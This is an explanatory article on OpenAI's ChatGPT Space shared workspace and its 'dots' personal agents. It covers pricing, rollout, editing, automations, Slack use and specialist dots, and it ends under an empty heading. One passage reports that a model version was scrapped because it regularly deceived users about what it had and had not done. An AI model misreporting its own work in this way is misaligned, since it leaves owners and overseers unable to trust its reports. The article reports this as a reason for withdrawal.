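# ChatGPT Space: a shared workspace for teams and their personal AI agents

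## What are ChatGPT Space and dots, and who can use them?

ChatGPT Space is a shared workspace in ChatGPT that stores documents, slides, images and uploaded files, which coworkers and AI can edit together. Dots are personal AI agents in ChatGPT that keep working for their owners between conversations and can work on the files in Space. OpenAI announced both on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual conference for software developers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company made more than 20 announcements that day and had 1.2 billion weekly users. Space and dots are available only to some paying users.

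### From chatbot to agent

When used as a chatbot, ChatGPT answers each message and then does nothing until the next one. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. ChatGPT had agents before OpenAI added dots. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs that end in a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. The user can follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions. Codex is OpenAI's agent for software development. A dot can start tasks in both ChatGPT Work and Codex, which affects how OpenAI counts usage.

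OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a dot as a "proactive assistant" that keeps making progress on a goal between conversations and that its owner can pause at any time. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps running when the app is closed. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot assigned to monitor an internet bill, which could flag a price rise and look for a better deal, whereas a chatbot would need its user to notice the rise first.

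To do this kind of work, a dot needs access to other services. A connected app is an outside service, such as email or the workplace messaging system Slack, that a user has allowed ChatGPT or a dot to use. A plugin is an add-on that connects ChatGPT or a dot to another service or gives it a new function. The two terms overlap. OpenAI describes plugins as packages that can contain apps, app templates, and skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task), and it turned its App Directory into a Plugin Directory when it launched ChatGPT Work. A plugin may well include a connected app, but some plugins have their own functions, such as taking notes in meetings.

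*Vibe Check*, a hands-on rundown of DevDay, called Space a "Google Drive–like place" to work with a dot (Shipper, 2026). The basic document in Space is the page, which can combine text, images, charts, files and comments.

### The copying that Space is supposed to end

Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, describes the routine that OpenAI wants to eliminate. A user brainstorms in ChatGPT, pastes the result into a document elsewhere, invites coworkers, collects their feedback, and then returns to the chatbot for another round. After the first paste there are two versions of the text, and ChatGPT has only the older one. Someone has to copy every change a coworker makes back into the chat, or the next draft won't include it. In Space, the coworkers, ChatGPT and the dots all edit the same copy.

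OpenAI had already promised an end to copying and pasting with Canvas, an earlier ChatGPT feature that opens a live document for the user and ChatGPT to write in together. In its training material for Canvas, OpenAI tells readers they can draft reports and proposals without copying and pasting back and forth. But the collaboration it describes is between a person and ChatGPT, and doesn't include coworkers. OpenAI also had group chats, where several people could talk with ChatGPT at once, but began retiring them on 9 July 2026, according to its help index, *ChatGPT*. Space seems to be a second attempt both at letting people write documents with ChatGPT and at letting teams work with it together.

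OpenAI calls the product "Space", in the singular. Much of the press uses the plural for the same product, as in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together* (Hale, 2026), though *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) uses the singular. The entry on teams in OpenAI's help index refers to sharing "pages, Spaces, and recurring work", where the plural seems to mean individual shared areas rather than the product. Newspapers also tend to capitalize "Dots", while OpenAI does not.

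### Library and workspace agents

Space replaces an older part of ChatGPT called Library, but only for users whose plan includes Space. Library is mostly storage, where people find and organise saved files and favourite products and places. OpenAI still lists it among the features of Go, its cheapest paid plan. One user may therefore see Library while another sees Space, without a fault in either account.

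The closest predecessor of dots is the workspace agent. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 22 April, presented agents that a team builds once and uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. They run on Codex in the cloud, can follow a schedule, and keep working while everyone is away. OpenAI's examples are narrow office chores. One agent pulls data every Friday, makes charts, writes a summary and shares a report with the team. Another checks employees' software requests against the list of approved tools and files a ticket when IT needs to act. Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling said that a sales agent there now automatically does work that used to take its sales staff five to six hours a week. Because his statement is a customer testimonial in a product announcement, it is better evidence of what people wanted the agents for than of how well they usually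 work.

Dots keep many parts of workspace agents, including the cloud computer, the memory, the connections to other services and the requests for approval before sensitive steps. But a workspace agent belongs to a team and performs a workflow defined in advance, whereas a dot belongs to one person and works on whatever goals that person has. Alongside personal dots, OpenAI announced a team version called specialist dots, which belong to an organisation and have one defined responsibility each. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese rundown of the conference, gives accounting, marketing and legal work as examples.

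### The rollout so far

Space began rolling out to Pro, Business and Enterprise users at the launch on 29 September. Pro is the expensive plan for individuals, Business is for companies that buy seats for their staff, and Enterprise is for large organisations.

Fewer people could use dots at first. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes the September launch as open only to Pro subscribers, but 凤凰网 and Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) also list Business Premium, the more expensive of the two kinds of Business seat. The launch probably included both groups. Enterprise customers had a preview, in which staff could use dots if their administrator (the person who sets the organisation's rules for ChatGPT) switched them on.

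When Ortiz asked why so few people could use dots, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that they need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. When OpenAI widened access in December, Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models had made it possible to offer them on cheaper plans, which fits at least the first of Altman's reasons.

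On November 18, dots became available in eligible Enterprise workspaces unless the administrator opted out. The next day, OpenAI began a limited test of dots on its $20 Plus plan (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*). On November 20, it made Space available to adults on Plus (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*). For about two weeks, most Plus subscribers had Space but not dots, although OpenAI had launched the two together.

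OpenAI began to close that gap on 2 December, when *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced dots for Plus subscribers in all regions where OpenAI supports ChatGPT and opened them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Thesis9 describes the Plus rollout as gradual, so some eligible subscribers may still be waiting in early December. Organisations that have their ChatGPT data stored or processed in the United Arab Emirates cannot use dots. Plus and Pro subscribers can have a dot pay for things through ChatGPT Wallet only in the US, and the owner must approve each purchase.

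### Plans and prices

Neither Space nor a dot has a price of its own on the personal plans. Both come with the subscription, so the practical question is which subscription. As of early December 2026:

| Plan | US price per month | Space | Personal dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | No |
| Go | $8 | No | No |
| Plus | $20 | Yes, for adults | Yes, from age 18; rollout under way |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Yes | Yes, from age 18 |
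| Business Standard | Per user | Yes | Yes, one per member |
| Business Premium | Per user | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | Per user | Yes | Yes, one per member, unless the administrator opts out |

The Go price comes from Gulf News' *OpenAI’s cheaper ChatGPT Go plan goes global after India debut*. Eligible Edu (university) and Healthcare (medical organisation) workspaces can also use dots, on the same terms as Enterprise.

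The December change cut the price of a dot for private users from $100 a month to $20. Keverenge points out that Meta's agent Muse is free and can also watch listings or flag a missed email in the countries where Meta offers it. OpenAI introduced the $500 version of Pro at DevDay alongside dots (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*), but users don't need that version to get a dot. According to 凤凰网, it offered 25 times the usage of Plus at launch and access to OpenAI's fastest service.

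Enterprise customers will pay separately for dots, but billing has not started. *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026), from the small technology site Digital Matters, reports that OpenAI moved the start of billing from 18 November 2026 to 14 January 2027. Dots still came on by default on 18 November, so if the report is right, large organisations have eight weeks of free use. That is generous, but staff could also come to rely on dots before anyone sees what they cost. OpenAI did something similar with workspace agents in April, when it offered two free weeks and then charged in credits, the prepaid units it sells for extra usage.

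### How OpenAI counts usage

Every subscription comes with a usage allowance. Talking to a dot doesn't count toward it, but the tasks a dot starts in Codex or ChatGPT Work do, exactly as if the owner had started them. For example, a long conversation with a dot about what to put in a sales report uses none of the allowance, but having the dot build the report in ChatGPT Work uses some. A dot can work without anyone at the keyboard, so it can use the allowance while its owner is asleep.

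Codex and ChatGPT Work share usage limits on eligible plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*), so heavy use of Codex leaves less for a dot's tasks, and vice versa. On the Business plan, Premium seats include more of this shared usage than Standard seats. Pro subscribers may be able to buy credits, which OpenAI draws on only after their included usage runs out. OpenAI also sells credits to Business and Enterprise customers.

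OpenAI said at DevDay that it would halve the usage allowance on the $200 Pro plan from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). Subscribers objected, and on 30 October the company instead announced that it was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans and on Business Premium. If the doubling applied to the halved figure, $200 subscribers ended up with roughly their original allowance, while subscribers to the other plans got more. OpenAI also said it would continue to offer "extended" limits for dots, a word that suggests the permanent limits will be lower.

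Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* describes a test, among some Pro subscribers, of a single allowance for both ordinary chat and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI reportedly plans to extend it to Plus, Pro and Business in December. Ordinary questions to ChatGPT would then reduce the allowance left for a dot's tasks.

### A team on three plans

Suppose three freelancers are planning a stand at a trade fair. Mara, in Chicago, pays $100 a month for Pro. Jonas, in Berlin, pays $20 for Plus. Tom uses ChatGPT for free.

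In October, Mara can write the plan as a page in Space and have a dot track down the missing details, but neither of the others can join her there. From 20 November, Jonas can open and edit the page. He can't create a dot yet, because Plus users and people in the EU are both excluded until 2 December, and he is in both groups. After that, he can create one as soon as the rollout reaches his account. Mara can ask her dot which suppliers have replied without using any of her allowance. If the dot starts a task in ChatGPT Work to turn the replies into a budget spreadsheet, the task counts against Mara's allowance, not Jonas's, even though both will use the spreadsheet.

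Tom cannot open the page even if Mara shares it with him, because free users cannot open shared pages in Space. Mara has to email him the text and paste his comments back into the page, which is the routine Space is supposed to end. The $8 Go plan would not help, since it includes neither Space nor a dot. Tom's cheapest option is Plus, which would raise the team's total from $120 to $140 a month and also give him a dot, provided he is at least 18.

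## How do people and AI work on the same files in Space?

People can keep many kinds of files in Space, but coworkers and AI do most of their joint editing in pages and slide decks.

### Finding and organising files

On the web, users open Space by clicking the second icon in the bar at the far left of ChatGPT, according to Mstimaj's *Ask ChatGPT for a page, not an answer*, a short tutorial made on a Plus account on 29 November. Pages that a user makes from a chat automatically appear in Space under "Your items". Space also has folders.

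OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* use "a space", with a small s, for an area inside Space that holds the material for one project. A user creates it, adds pages and files, and shares it with other people. Space did not replace ChatGPT's Projects feature, which holds chats, files and instructions for ChatGPT, so someone could easily have the conversations about a product launch in a Project and the launch plan in a space.

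At launch, people could find, read and share pages on their phones, but they needed the web version or the desktop app to create or edit them.

### Uploading a file or having ChatGPT make one

The simplest way to start is to upload an existing file. Even without an editor, people can prepare files on a phone. Since 1 October, iPhone users have been able to use the ChatGPT camera to combine several photographed pages into one PDF to upload to a chat. On 6 October, OpenAI let paying users upload audio to a chat, so they can turn a recorded interview into a transcript and use it as source material for a document. OpenAI warns that the transcripts may contain errors.

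ChatGPT Work, the agent for longer jobs, can also create a file from scratch. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* advises users to describe the file and its purpose, attach the sources, and specify the format and where ChatGPT should create the file. It also advises them to list anything that must stay the same, such as formulas, branding or the order of slides.

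A user who wants a shared document should ask ChatGPT to create it in Space. Files that ChatGPT Work creates in the cloud may go to Library or Space, but files that the desktop app creates locally may stay in a folder on that computer, where coworkers won't find them.

### Turning a conversation into a page

A user can also ask for a page in an ordinary chat. Mstimaj asked ChatGPT to make a page in Space with a packing list for a two-night trip, grouped into clothes, toiletries and documents. About seven seconds later, a card appeared in the chat with the page's name, a count of 22 checklist items and a button to open the page. The page opened beside the chat, and every item had a box to tick. On an account that still has Library, the same request produces an ordinary reply.

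A packing list is an easy test because it needs no sources and a mistake does little harm. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (2026) describes more ambitious uses, such as turning a conversation into an interactive study guide or a presentation.

### Starting from a template

Users can start a page in Space from a template or begin writing without one. OpenAI gives more detail about the templates in ChatGPT Work, which are for documents, spreadsheets and presentations that people make repeatedly, such as weekly reports.

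A ChatGPT Work template combines an example file with instructions for reusing it. To make one, the user selects a tool called Template Creator, attaches a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file (or links to a Google file), and explains what should stay the same and what will change each time. For a project brief, the headings, table structure and tone might stay the same while the content comes from new notes. For a one-time task, OpenAI recommends just attaching the example file and saying what to copy from it.

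Sharing these templates takes more work than sharing a page. They start out personal, and templates made on the web don't sync with those saved on a computer. To give one to the whole organisation, its creator has to package it as a plugin and ask an administrator to publish it. Coworkers also need their own access to any file the template links to. Before sharing a template, the creator should check its example file for internal figures.

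### Editing, commenting and asking for changes

People can type directly into a page, as in a word processor. They can also ask ChatGPT for a change by typing a sentence into a box labelled "Work with this page". ChatGPT can rewrite a section, add a chart or build something interactive.

A specific request, such as "shorten the second paragraph and keep all the dates", is safer than "make this better", which leaves ChatGPT free to rewrite a paragraph the team has already agreed on. For files open in the desktop app's sidebar, OpenAI suggests that users select the part to change before describing the result they want. For example, a user can highlight a claim and ask for its source, or select a chart and ask for a clearer label.

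Coworkers can leave comments for each other, and Keverenge reports that they can also use comments to request a specific edit or hand a job to ChatGPT or a dot. This keeps the request next to the text, so coworkers can see why the text changed. If the request were made in a private chat, only the person who made it would know.

Each person on a shared page works with their own ChatGPT. Sharing the page doesn't share anyone's private chats or memory (the details ChatGPT retains about a user), so two coworkers who ask for the same rewrite may get different results. For example, someone who has discussed a customer with ChatGPT for weeks may get a better draft than a coworker who hasn't, and the coworker won't see why. Teams can reduce this problem by putting the important background on the page.

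### What it means to build a document for agents

In Space, the AI can change a document directly. Google designed Google Docs for people using a screen, mouse and keyboard, so an agent that edits a document there through a browser has to find the text, select it, type the replacement and check that the change appeared.

Shipper wrote a DevDay review in Space and found that the obvious benefit was not having to switch between ChatGPT and another app while writing. A less obvious benefit was speed, because a dot's edits through the browser in Google Docs "practically crawl in", while documents in Space don't have that lag. Shipper also wrote that a dot can do anything in a document that its user can, and that users can tag it there instead of returning to the chat. These are impressions from a few days of testing, without timings, but it makes sense that editing through a browser would be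 slower.

However, AI can also edit Google files without using a browser. ChatGPT Work can create and edit Google Docs, Sheets and Slides through a connected Google app if the user's plan and administrator allow it. Google's own AI, Gemini, also works inside Docs. So Shipper's comparison shows that Space is faster than the slowest way of using Google Docs, but its advantage over a direct connection may be much smaller.

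### Simultaneous edits, version history and undo

OpenAI says teammates can edit the same slide deck "in real time", meaning that each person sees the others' changes as they happen. Its launch note for pages says only that collaborators can work on the same page, but Keverenge describes real-time editing on pages too.

Neither launch note covers what happens when two people change the same sentence at once, or when ChatGPT rewrites a paragraph while someone is typing in it. Neither mentions a version history (a record of earlier drafts that users can restore) or an undo command. The omission is only weak evidence that Space lacks these features, because release notes are short and rarely list basic functions. But a team should check how Space handles all of this before putting important work there.

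Undo matters more when AI can edit, because a single request to ChatGPT can change a whole page, while a person usually changes a sentence at a time. A coworker may not notice for days that a careful qualification has disappeared. Until a team has tested how to restore old text, it would be sensible to copy a page before asking for a large rewrite.

OpenAI says that in some accounts, Library has a "Recently deleted" area where users can restore a file before ChatGPT permanently deletes it, normally within 30 days. Space may have something similar, since it replaced Library. But that would only restore deleted files, not earlier versions of a page that still exists.

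### What each type of file can do

Space started with pages and uploaded files, and OpenAI added slides about two weeks later.

| File type | What it can hold or do | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Text, images, charts, tables, files, checklists, comments and interactive tools | In Space since 29 September |
| Slides | Text, images, shapes, charts and comments; users can present directly from ChatGPT | In Space since 16 October; rollout to Plus began on 20 November |
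| Spreadsheets | Sheets, formulas and charts | ChatGPT Work can create the files; OpenAI listed a shared editor in Space as "coming soon" at launch |
| Images | Pictures that users upload or ChatGPT generates, alone or in pages and slides | In Space since 29 September |
| Sites | Interactive websites and simple apps | A separate ChatGPT feature, on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise |

A team can store a budget spreadsheet in Space, but it probably can't yet edit the cells together there as it would in Google Sheets. Shipper wrote on launch day that OpenAI was introducing its own apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides, but Keverenge reported a day later that slides and spreadsheets were still to come. The release notes support Keverenge on slides and list no spreadsheet editor through the end of October. TechRepublic's account of the November expansion mentions only pages and slides.

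Sites and interactive pages can both contain working tools, but they differ mainly in audience. Coworkers write and edit a page together, while a site's owner publishes it for visitors. OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* gives the examples of an issue dashboard and a document finder, in which each visitor uses their own connected apps and permissions. An owner or editor can change a site and review the changes before publishing them, whereas people with a shared page open may see a change as soon as someone makes it.

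### Exporting the work

Slides have the clearest options for use outside ChatGPT. On the web, users can export a deck to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides. In the desktop app, they can open it in PowerPoint or Apple's Keynote if the program is installed.

An exported deck is a separate copy, so if a client corrects a price in the PowerPoint file, someone has to make the same correction in Space. ChatGPT can help inside PowerPoint through an add-in. OpenAI recommends giving it precise requests, such as adding a slide about risks after the market overview without changing the slides around it, and warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes when it edits or deletes content.

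The launch note for pages lists no export formats. Someone who needs a page in Google Docs could ask ChatGPT Work to create a Google Doc from the page's text, but checklists and interactive tools may not transfer.

### From three files to a launch plan

Suppose a small company wants to launch a bicycle light on 4 May. Nadia manages the product, Omar runs marketing, Claire handles the money and Ben runs sales. All four have Space through the company's Business plan. They start with a product brief in Word, a budget in Excel and the supplier's delivery schedule as a PDF.

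1. **Nadia** creates a space for the launch, uploads the three files and shares it with the others.
2. **Nadia** asks ChatGPT to make a page from the files, with a timetable, a budget and a list of tasks. She also asks it to point out any contradictions between the files.
3. **ChatGPT** writes the page and adds a chart of the $60,000 budget. It notes that the brief gives 4 May as the launch date, but the supplier won't deliver the lights until 11 May.
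4. **Nadia** calls the supplier, who can't deliver sooner. She moves the launch to 18 May and corrects the timetable.
5. **Claire** compares the chart with the Excel file. ChatGPT has used an old sheet, which gives $10,000 for the launch event instead of the approved $8,000. She corrects the text and asks ChatGPT to redraw the chart with a total of $58,000.
6. **Omar** rewrites the introduction and adds a photograph. Meanwhile **Ben** leaves a comment asking ChatGPT to turn the sales tasks into a checklist with a name beside each one.
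7. **ChatGPT** makes the checklist but leaves two tasks without a name, because the files don't say who should do them. **Ben** assigns both.
8. **Nadia** reads the whole page and tells the team that it is final.
9. **Omar** asks ChatGPT Work to make an eight-slide presentation in Space from the page, and attaches last year's deck as an example of the style.
10. **ChatGPT** builds the deck. **Omar** shortens the text while **Claire** checks the figures in the same deck.
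11. **Ben** presents it to the sales staff directly from ChatGPT. **Omar** exports a PowerPoint copy for a shop that doesn't use ChatGPT.

In this example, ChatGPT does most of the drafting, while the people make the decisions and catch the mistake in the budget. Claire had to open the original file to find the mistake, because $10,000 is a plausible price for an event and nobody could have spotted the error from the page alone.

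The order of the steps also matters. If Omar had asked for the slides before Claire checked the budget, the wrong figure would have been in both documents. OpenAI's *Creating slides and docs* follows a similar order, but in Google Docs and Google Slides rather than Space. It turns a meeting transcript into a document, makes a slide deck from the refined document, and saves both as templates. OpenAI advises users to say at the start what needs checking before delivery. If Nadia had told ChatGPT to use only the approved budget, Claire might have had nothing to correct.

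### Keeping a page up to date

If the supplier delays the lights again, both the timetable on the page and the slides will be wrong. OpenAI's release notes don't describe any feature that updates slides when the page they were made from changes, so someone has to correct both.

OpenAI has planned a feature called "Keep updated" that would update pages automatically. Keverenge reported that it wasn't available at launch, and it had not appeared in the release notes by 30 October. In the meantime, users can set up an automation, a standing instruction that ChatGPT carries out at set times or in response to an event.

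ChatGPT had scheduled automations before Space. CMOtech reported in June that users could create one by typing a request, that it could run at most once an hour, and that ChatGPT might pause it after a period without attention. The limit was five active tasks on Plus, 10 on Business, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise, though OpenAI may have changed these limits since. On 29 September OpenAI added automations that start when something changes in a connected app, if the app's plugin supports them. Dots can also keep shared work up to date as plans change.

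In each case, the user has to decide what the AI should watch and what it should do. For the bicycle light, Nadia might write: "Every weekday at 8 a.m., read the supplier's Slack channel and the budget file. If a delivery date or cost has changed, tell me what changed, link to the source and suggest new wording for the page. Don't change the launch date." This gives ChatGPT its sources, the changes to look for and a schedule, and leaves the most important decision, the launch date, to Nadia.

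Asking the AI to suggest wording is more cautious than letting it edit the page. In OpenAI's similarly modest example of an automation triggered by an app event, ChatGPT prepares a summary when new information arrives in a channel. OpenAI doesn't say in that release note whether such an automation can write directly to a page in Space.

Someone needs to review the result either way. If the supplier writes "we might manage 7 May after all", ChatGPT could treat the tentative date as the new delivery date. It could also miss a real change, because an automation can only read what the connected account can access. If the supplier announces a delay in a private channel that Nadia hasn't joined, the automation won't find it.

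A paused automation may be harder to notice, since no message from ChatGPT could mean either that nothing has changed or that the automation has stopped. Nadia could ask for a short report every morning, even when nothing has changed, so she would know something was wrong if no report came.

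## What does a dot do for its user and the team?

A dot takes on an ongoing responsibility for its owner, such as keeping a plan current or sending bills on time, and checks on its own whether anything needs doing. Coworkers mostly encounter it through the pages it edits.

### The model, the computer and the apps

At launch, dots ran on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, reports that OpenAI announced the day before DevDay that it had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. This fault would be especially harmful in a dot, because an owner who has been away may have little to rely on besides the dot's own report.

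OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what people intend. It isn't clear which model dots use now. Samir Ahmed said more efficient models made the December expansion possible, so OpenAI has probably changed the model for at least some users.

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own browser as well as a cloud computer, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. A dot can use only the apps its owner has connected. If a site has no plugin, such as a supplier's ordering site, a dot can try to use it in its browser as a person would, although Shipper's experience with Google Docs suggests that this will be slow.

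### What a dot remembers

OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, describes dots as learning continuously from feedback. OpenAI expects a dot to gradually pick up its owner's preferences, way of thinking and standards for finished work.

The dot probably stores what it has learned and consults it before the next job, rather than OpenAI retraining the model for each owner. If so, a correction would help only the dot that received it, and a coworker who dislikes the same habit would have to correct their own dot too.

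A dot can reuse feedback more easily when it states a rule than when it only makes a complaint. "This report is too long" leaves the dot to guess the right length, while "keep the weekly report under 200 words and put the costs first" also applies to next week's report. Owners who ask for the cheapest hotel because this month's budget is tight should say that the request is an exception, or the dot may keep choosing the cheapest hotel in later months.

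### Noticing things before the owner asks

The biggest difference between a dot and ChatGPT Work is that a dot can start work on its own. ChatGPT Work can spend hours on a task, but someone has to assign it. A dot also does proactive research, which is background work that nobody has requested. It searches connected apps for anything relevant to its owner's goals. The tools for this research are read-only, so the dot can read calendars and emails but can't move meetings or send replies.

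In one of OpenAI's December examples, a dot notices that a TV its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks the shop's price-matching policy. This research only involves reading. Requesting a refund would change something outside the dot's own computer, so the dot does it only after the owner approves.

Other examples in the same announcement vary in how much action they involve. Watching websites for apartments within a budget is almost all reading. Rearranging shifts at a volunteer event affects other people's plans, so a mistake would be harder to fix.

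In a launch demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot pulls up the order and waits for approval before placing it. However, a dot that guessed wrong could easily interrupt someone who has already eaten.

Read-only tools prevent a dot from changing anything during its research, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion. A dot might mistake a cancelled order for a late one and suggest complaining to the supplier. The owner would then have to spot the error.

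A dot can also miss things because, like the automations in ChatGPT, it presumably sees only what its owner's connected accounts can see. Even if it reports no problems, there may be some in places it can't look.

### A forgotten invoice, from goal to payment

Suppose Mara, the freelancer in Chicago, often forgets to bill clients. She connects her email, calendar and accounting app to her dot and gives it a goal: "Make sure I bill every client within a week of finishing a job."

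On 3 November a client emails to approve Mara's final design. A week later the accounting app still has no invoice for the job. The dot searches Mara's sent mail in case she billed the client some other way, then looks up the contract, which sets a fee of $1,800 plus travel costs. These searches are proactive research, because Mara hasn't asked about this client.

To produce the new invoice, the dot starts a separate task in ChatGPT Work, passes on the contract and last month's invoice, and asks for the same style. The first draft leaves out $140 in train fares, so the dot sends it back with a correction. Mara can follow this in Activity View, which shows a dot's ongoing work and lets its owner redirect it. For programming work, such as writing a script to compare finished jobs with invoices every month, the dot could start a task in Codex instead.

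The dot then tells Mara when the client approved the design and that it found no invoice. It attaches a draft invoice for $1,940 and asks whether to send it.

Mara says no. She had promised the client 10% off the fee in a phone call that none of her connected apps has a record of. The dot changes the total to $1,760, Mara approves it, and the dot sends the invoice and watches for the payment. She also tells it to ask about discounts before drafting future invoices.

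The dot found an invoice that Mara had overlooked and might otherwise have forgotten until the end of the year. But if she had let it send invoices without asking her, it would have billed the client $180 too much, because it had no access to what she had said on the phone.

Some dots already do this sort of work outside demonstrations. Casey Newton of Platformer tested one named Kicker. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that it turned down a radio show that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. The form is the most informative example because most of the work was finding scattered information. However, Newton's testing was limited,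 and a few successes can't show how often a dot gets such a form wrong.

### Working on a page and answering in Slack

A dot can work directly in Space, where its owner can tag it inside a document. In the bicycle light launch, Nadia could make her dot responsible for the timetable on the launch page. When the supplier changes a delivery date, the dot could edit the timetable, or leave a comment if Nadia prefers to make the change herself.

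The dot could then update the slides, which don't change automatically when the page does. The launch demonstrations Keverenge lists include updating a presentation after a change of plan, turning interview transcripts into social media posts, rerunning a research analysis and fixing software bugs. Nadia would still have to tell Omar about the PowerPoint copy that went to the shop, because the dot can't correct a file on someone else's computer.

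Nadia can also message the dot from Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it keeps the context from ChatGPT. If she discussed the supplier with it at her desk, she can write "any news on the delivery?" in Slack on the train home without explaining which delivery she means. At launch, people could read pages on a phone but not edit them, but Nadia could presumably send her dot a correction and have it edit the page.

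OpenAI also offers voice calls with a dot. It is less certain whether users can text one. The Japanese announcement lists text messages among the ways to reach a dot, but Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, and Keverenge both described texting as still to come on launch day.

### Team tasks

If Nadia switches off her dot or leaves the company, nobody looks after the timetable any more. ChatGPT has team tasks for work that a whole group depends on. OpenAI's help index describes these as recurring work that people create, review and maintain with their team.

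A "team" is a group of coworkers in ChatGPT. A sales team might set up a task that summarises new orders every Monday. If someone notices that the summary leaves out returns, they could tell the others and have the task corrected for everyone.

ChatGPT also lets people share an ordinary scheduled task through a link. This works for passing a task on to someone else, while a team task suits work that several people will manage together.

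Coworkers should find out whose connected accounts a team task uses before relying on it. A task that reads the order list through Ben's account may stop working or lose some of its information when Ben changes jobs.

### ChatGPT itself in Slack and Microsoft Teams

Someone who says "I asked ChatGPT in Slack" could mean any of four things:

- **Slack as a connected app.** The user stays in ChatGPT and asks about Slack messages. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* suggests requests such as a summary of a channel's week or a list of everything unread.
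- **@ChatGPT.** The user mentions the organisation's shared assistant in a Slack conversation.
- **A personal dot.** The user messages their own dot from Slack.
- **A workspace agent.** The user calls on an agent that somebody built for a particular workflow and added to Slack.

The same confusion is possible with Microsoft Teams, where the connected app lets ChatGPT search what the user's own work or school account can see. With approval, ChatGPT can also send a message or manage a task in the to-do tool Microsoft Planner, according to OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app and setup in ChatGPT*.

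OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that @ChatGPT runs through a service account that the organisation sets up for it. An administrator writes its instructions and connects it to company tools. The user's Slack or Teams account only identifies who is asking. Of the four, @ChatGPT is the easiest to mistake for a personal assistant, because it has the same name as the chatbot people use alone.

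@ChatGPT doesn't automatically have the access of the person who mentions it. If Ben asks it for a price from the launch budget, it may be unable to open the file, even though Ben can. The administrator has to connect the place where the file is stored, through an account that has permission to read it. Even in a direct message, @ChatGPT doesn't switch to Ben's own ChatGPT account.

For some requests, @ChatGPT can request access to apps connected to Ben's account. Ben has to approve this, and in Slack he may see an option to allow the same level of access for a week. His approval doesn't let coworkers use those apps through @ChatGPT. When several people are in a conversation, the assistant may prompt Ben to confirm that a task is his.

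At launch, @ChatGPT had no memory, and it doesn't receive anyone's saved memories, custom instructions or past chats. It is therefore a poor substitute for a dot when a question depends on last week's conversation. It works well for requests that include all the necessary context, such as a short project update based on the current Slack thread.

Organisations can also restrict where people use it. Someone has to add @ChatGPT to a Slack channel before people can use it there, and the administrator can choose the channels where people may start conversations with it. These restrictions don't cover direct messages. @ChatGPT doesn't answer Slack guests, such as a freelancer with guest access to a client's Slack, or work in Slack Connect channels, which companies use to talk to each other.

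### Specialist dots

A personal dot is an awkward choice for work that belongs to the company. Suppose Claire's dot checks every supplier invoice against the order, using her access and following what it has learned about her preferences. If she goes on leave and pauses it, the invoices pile up.

A specialist dot avoids this because it belongs to the organisation and has its own identity and credentials. The company could put one in charge of supplier invoices, with access to the orders and the accounting system but not to Claire's email. Procurement and customer support have similar needs. Many people depend on the work, it has to continue when one of them is away, and the company needs to know afterwards who or what approved a purchase or answered a customer.

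The separate identity should also make mistakes easier to trace. If Claire's personal dot changed an order through her account, the ordering system might record the change as hers. A specialist dot has its own account, so the record could show that the dot made the change. An administrator could also remove the dot's access without locking Claire out.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* connects specialist dots with Microsoft Agent 365, a system for managing a company's AI agents. Microsoft launched it in November 2025, before dots existed, and designed it for agents from any maker. Microsoft (2025) warned that ungoverned agents would become the new "shadow IT", software that employees use without the IT department's knowledge. Agent 365 therefore keeps a registry of all the agents in an organisation and controls their access.

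Each agent in Agent 365 gets its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Microsoft (2025) says IT staff can use it to enforce "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its job requires. This suits specialist dots, since a dot with one job needs less access than a person with several. A company that already manages other agents in Agent 365 could also keep its specialist dots in the same list. It would still have to decide what each dot may do, and the list wouldn't show whether a dot does its job well.

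### Four helpers that are easy to confuse

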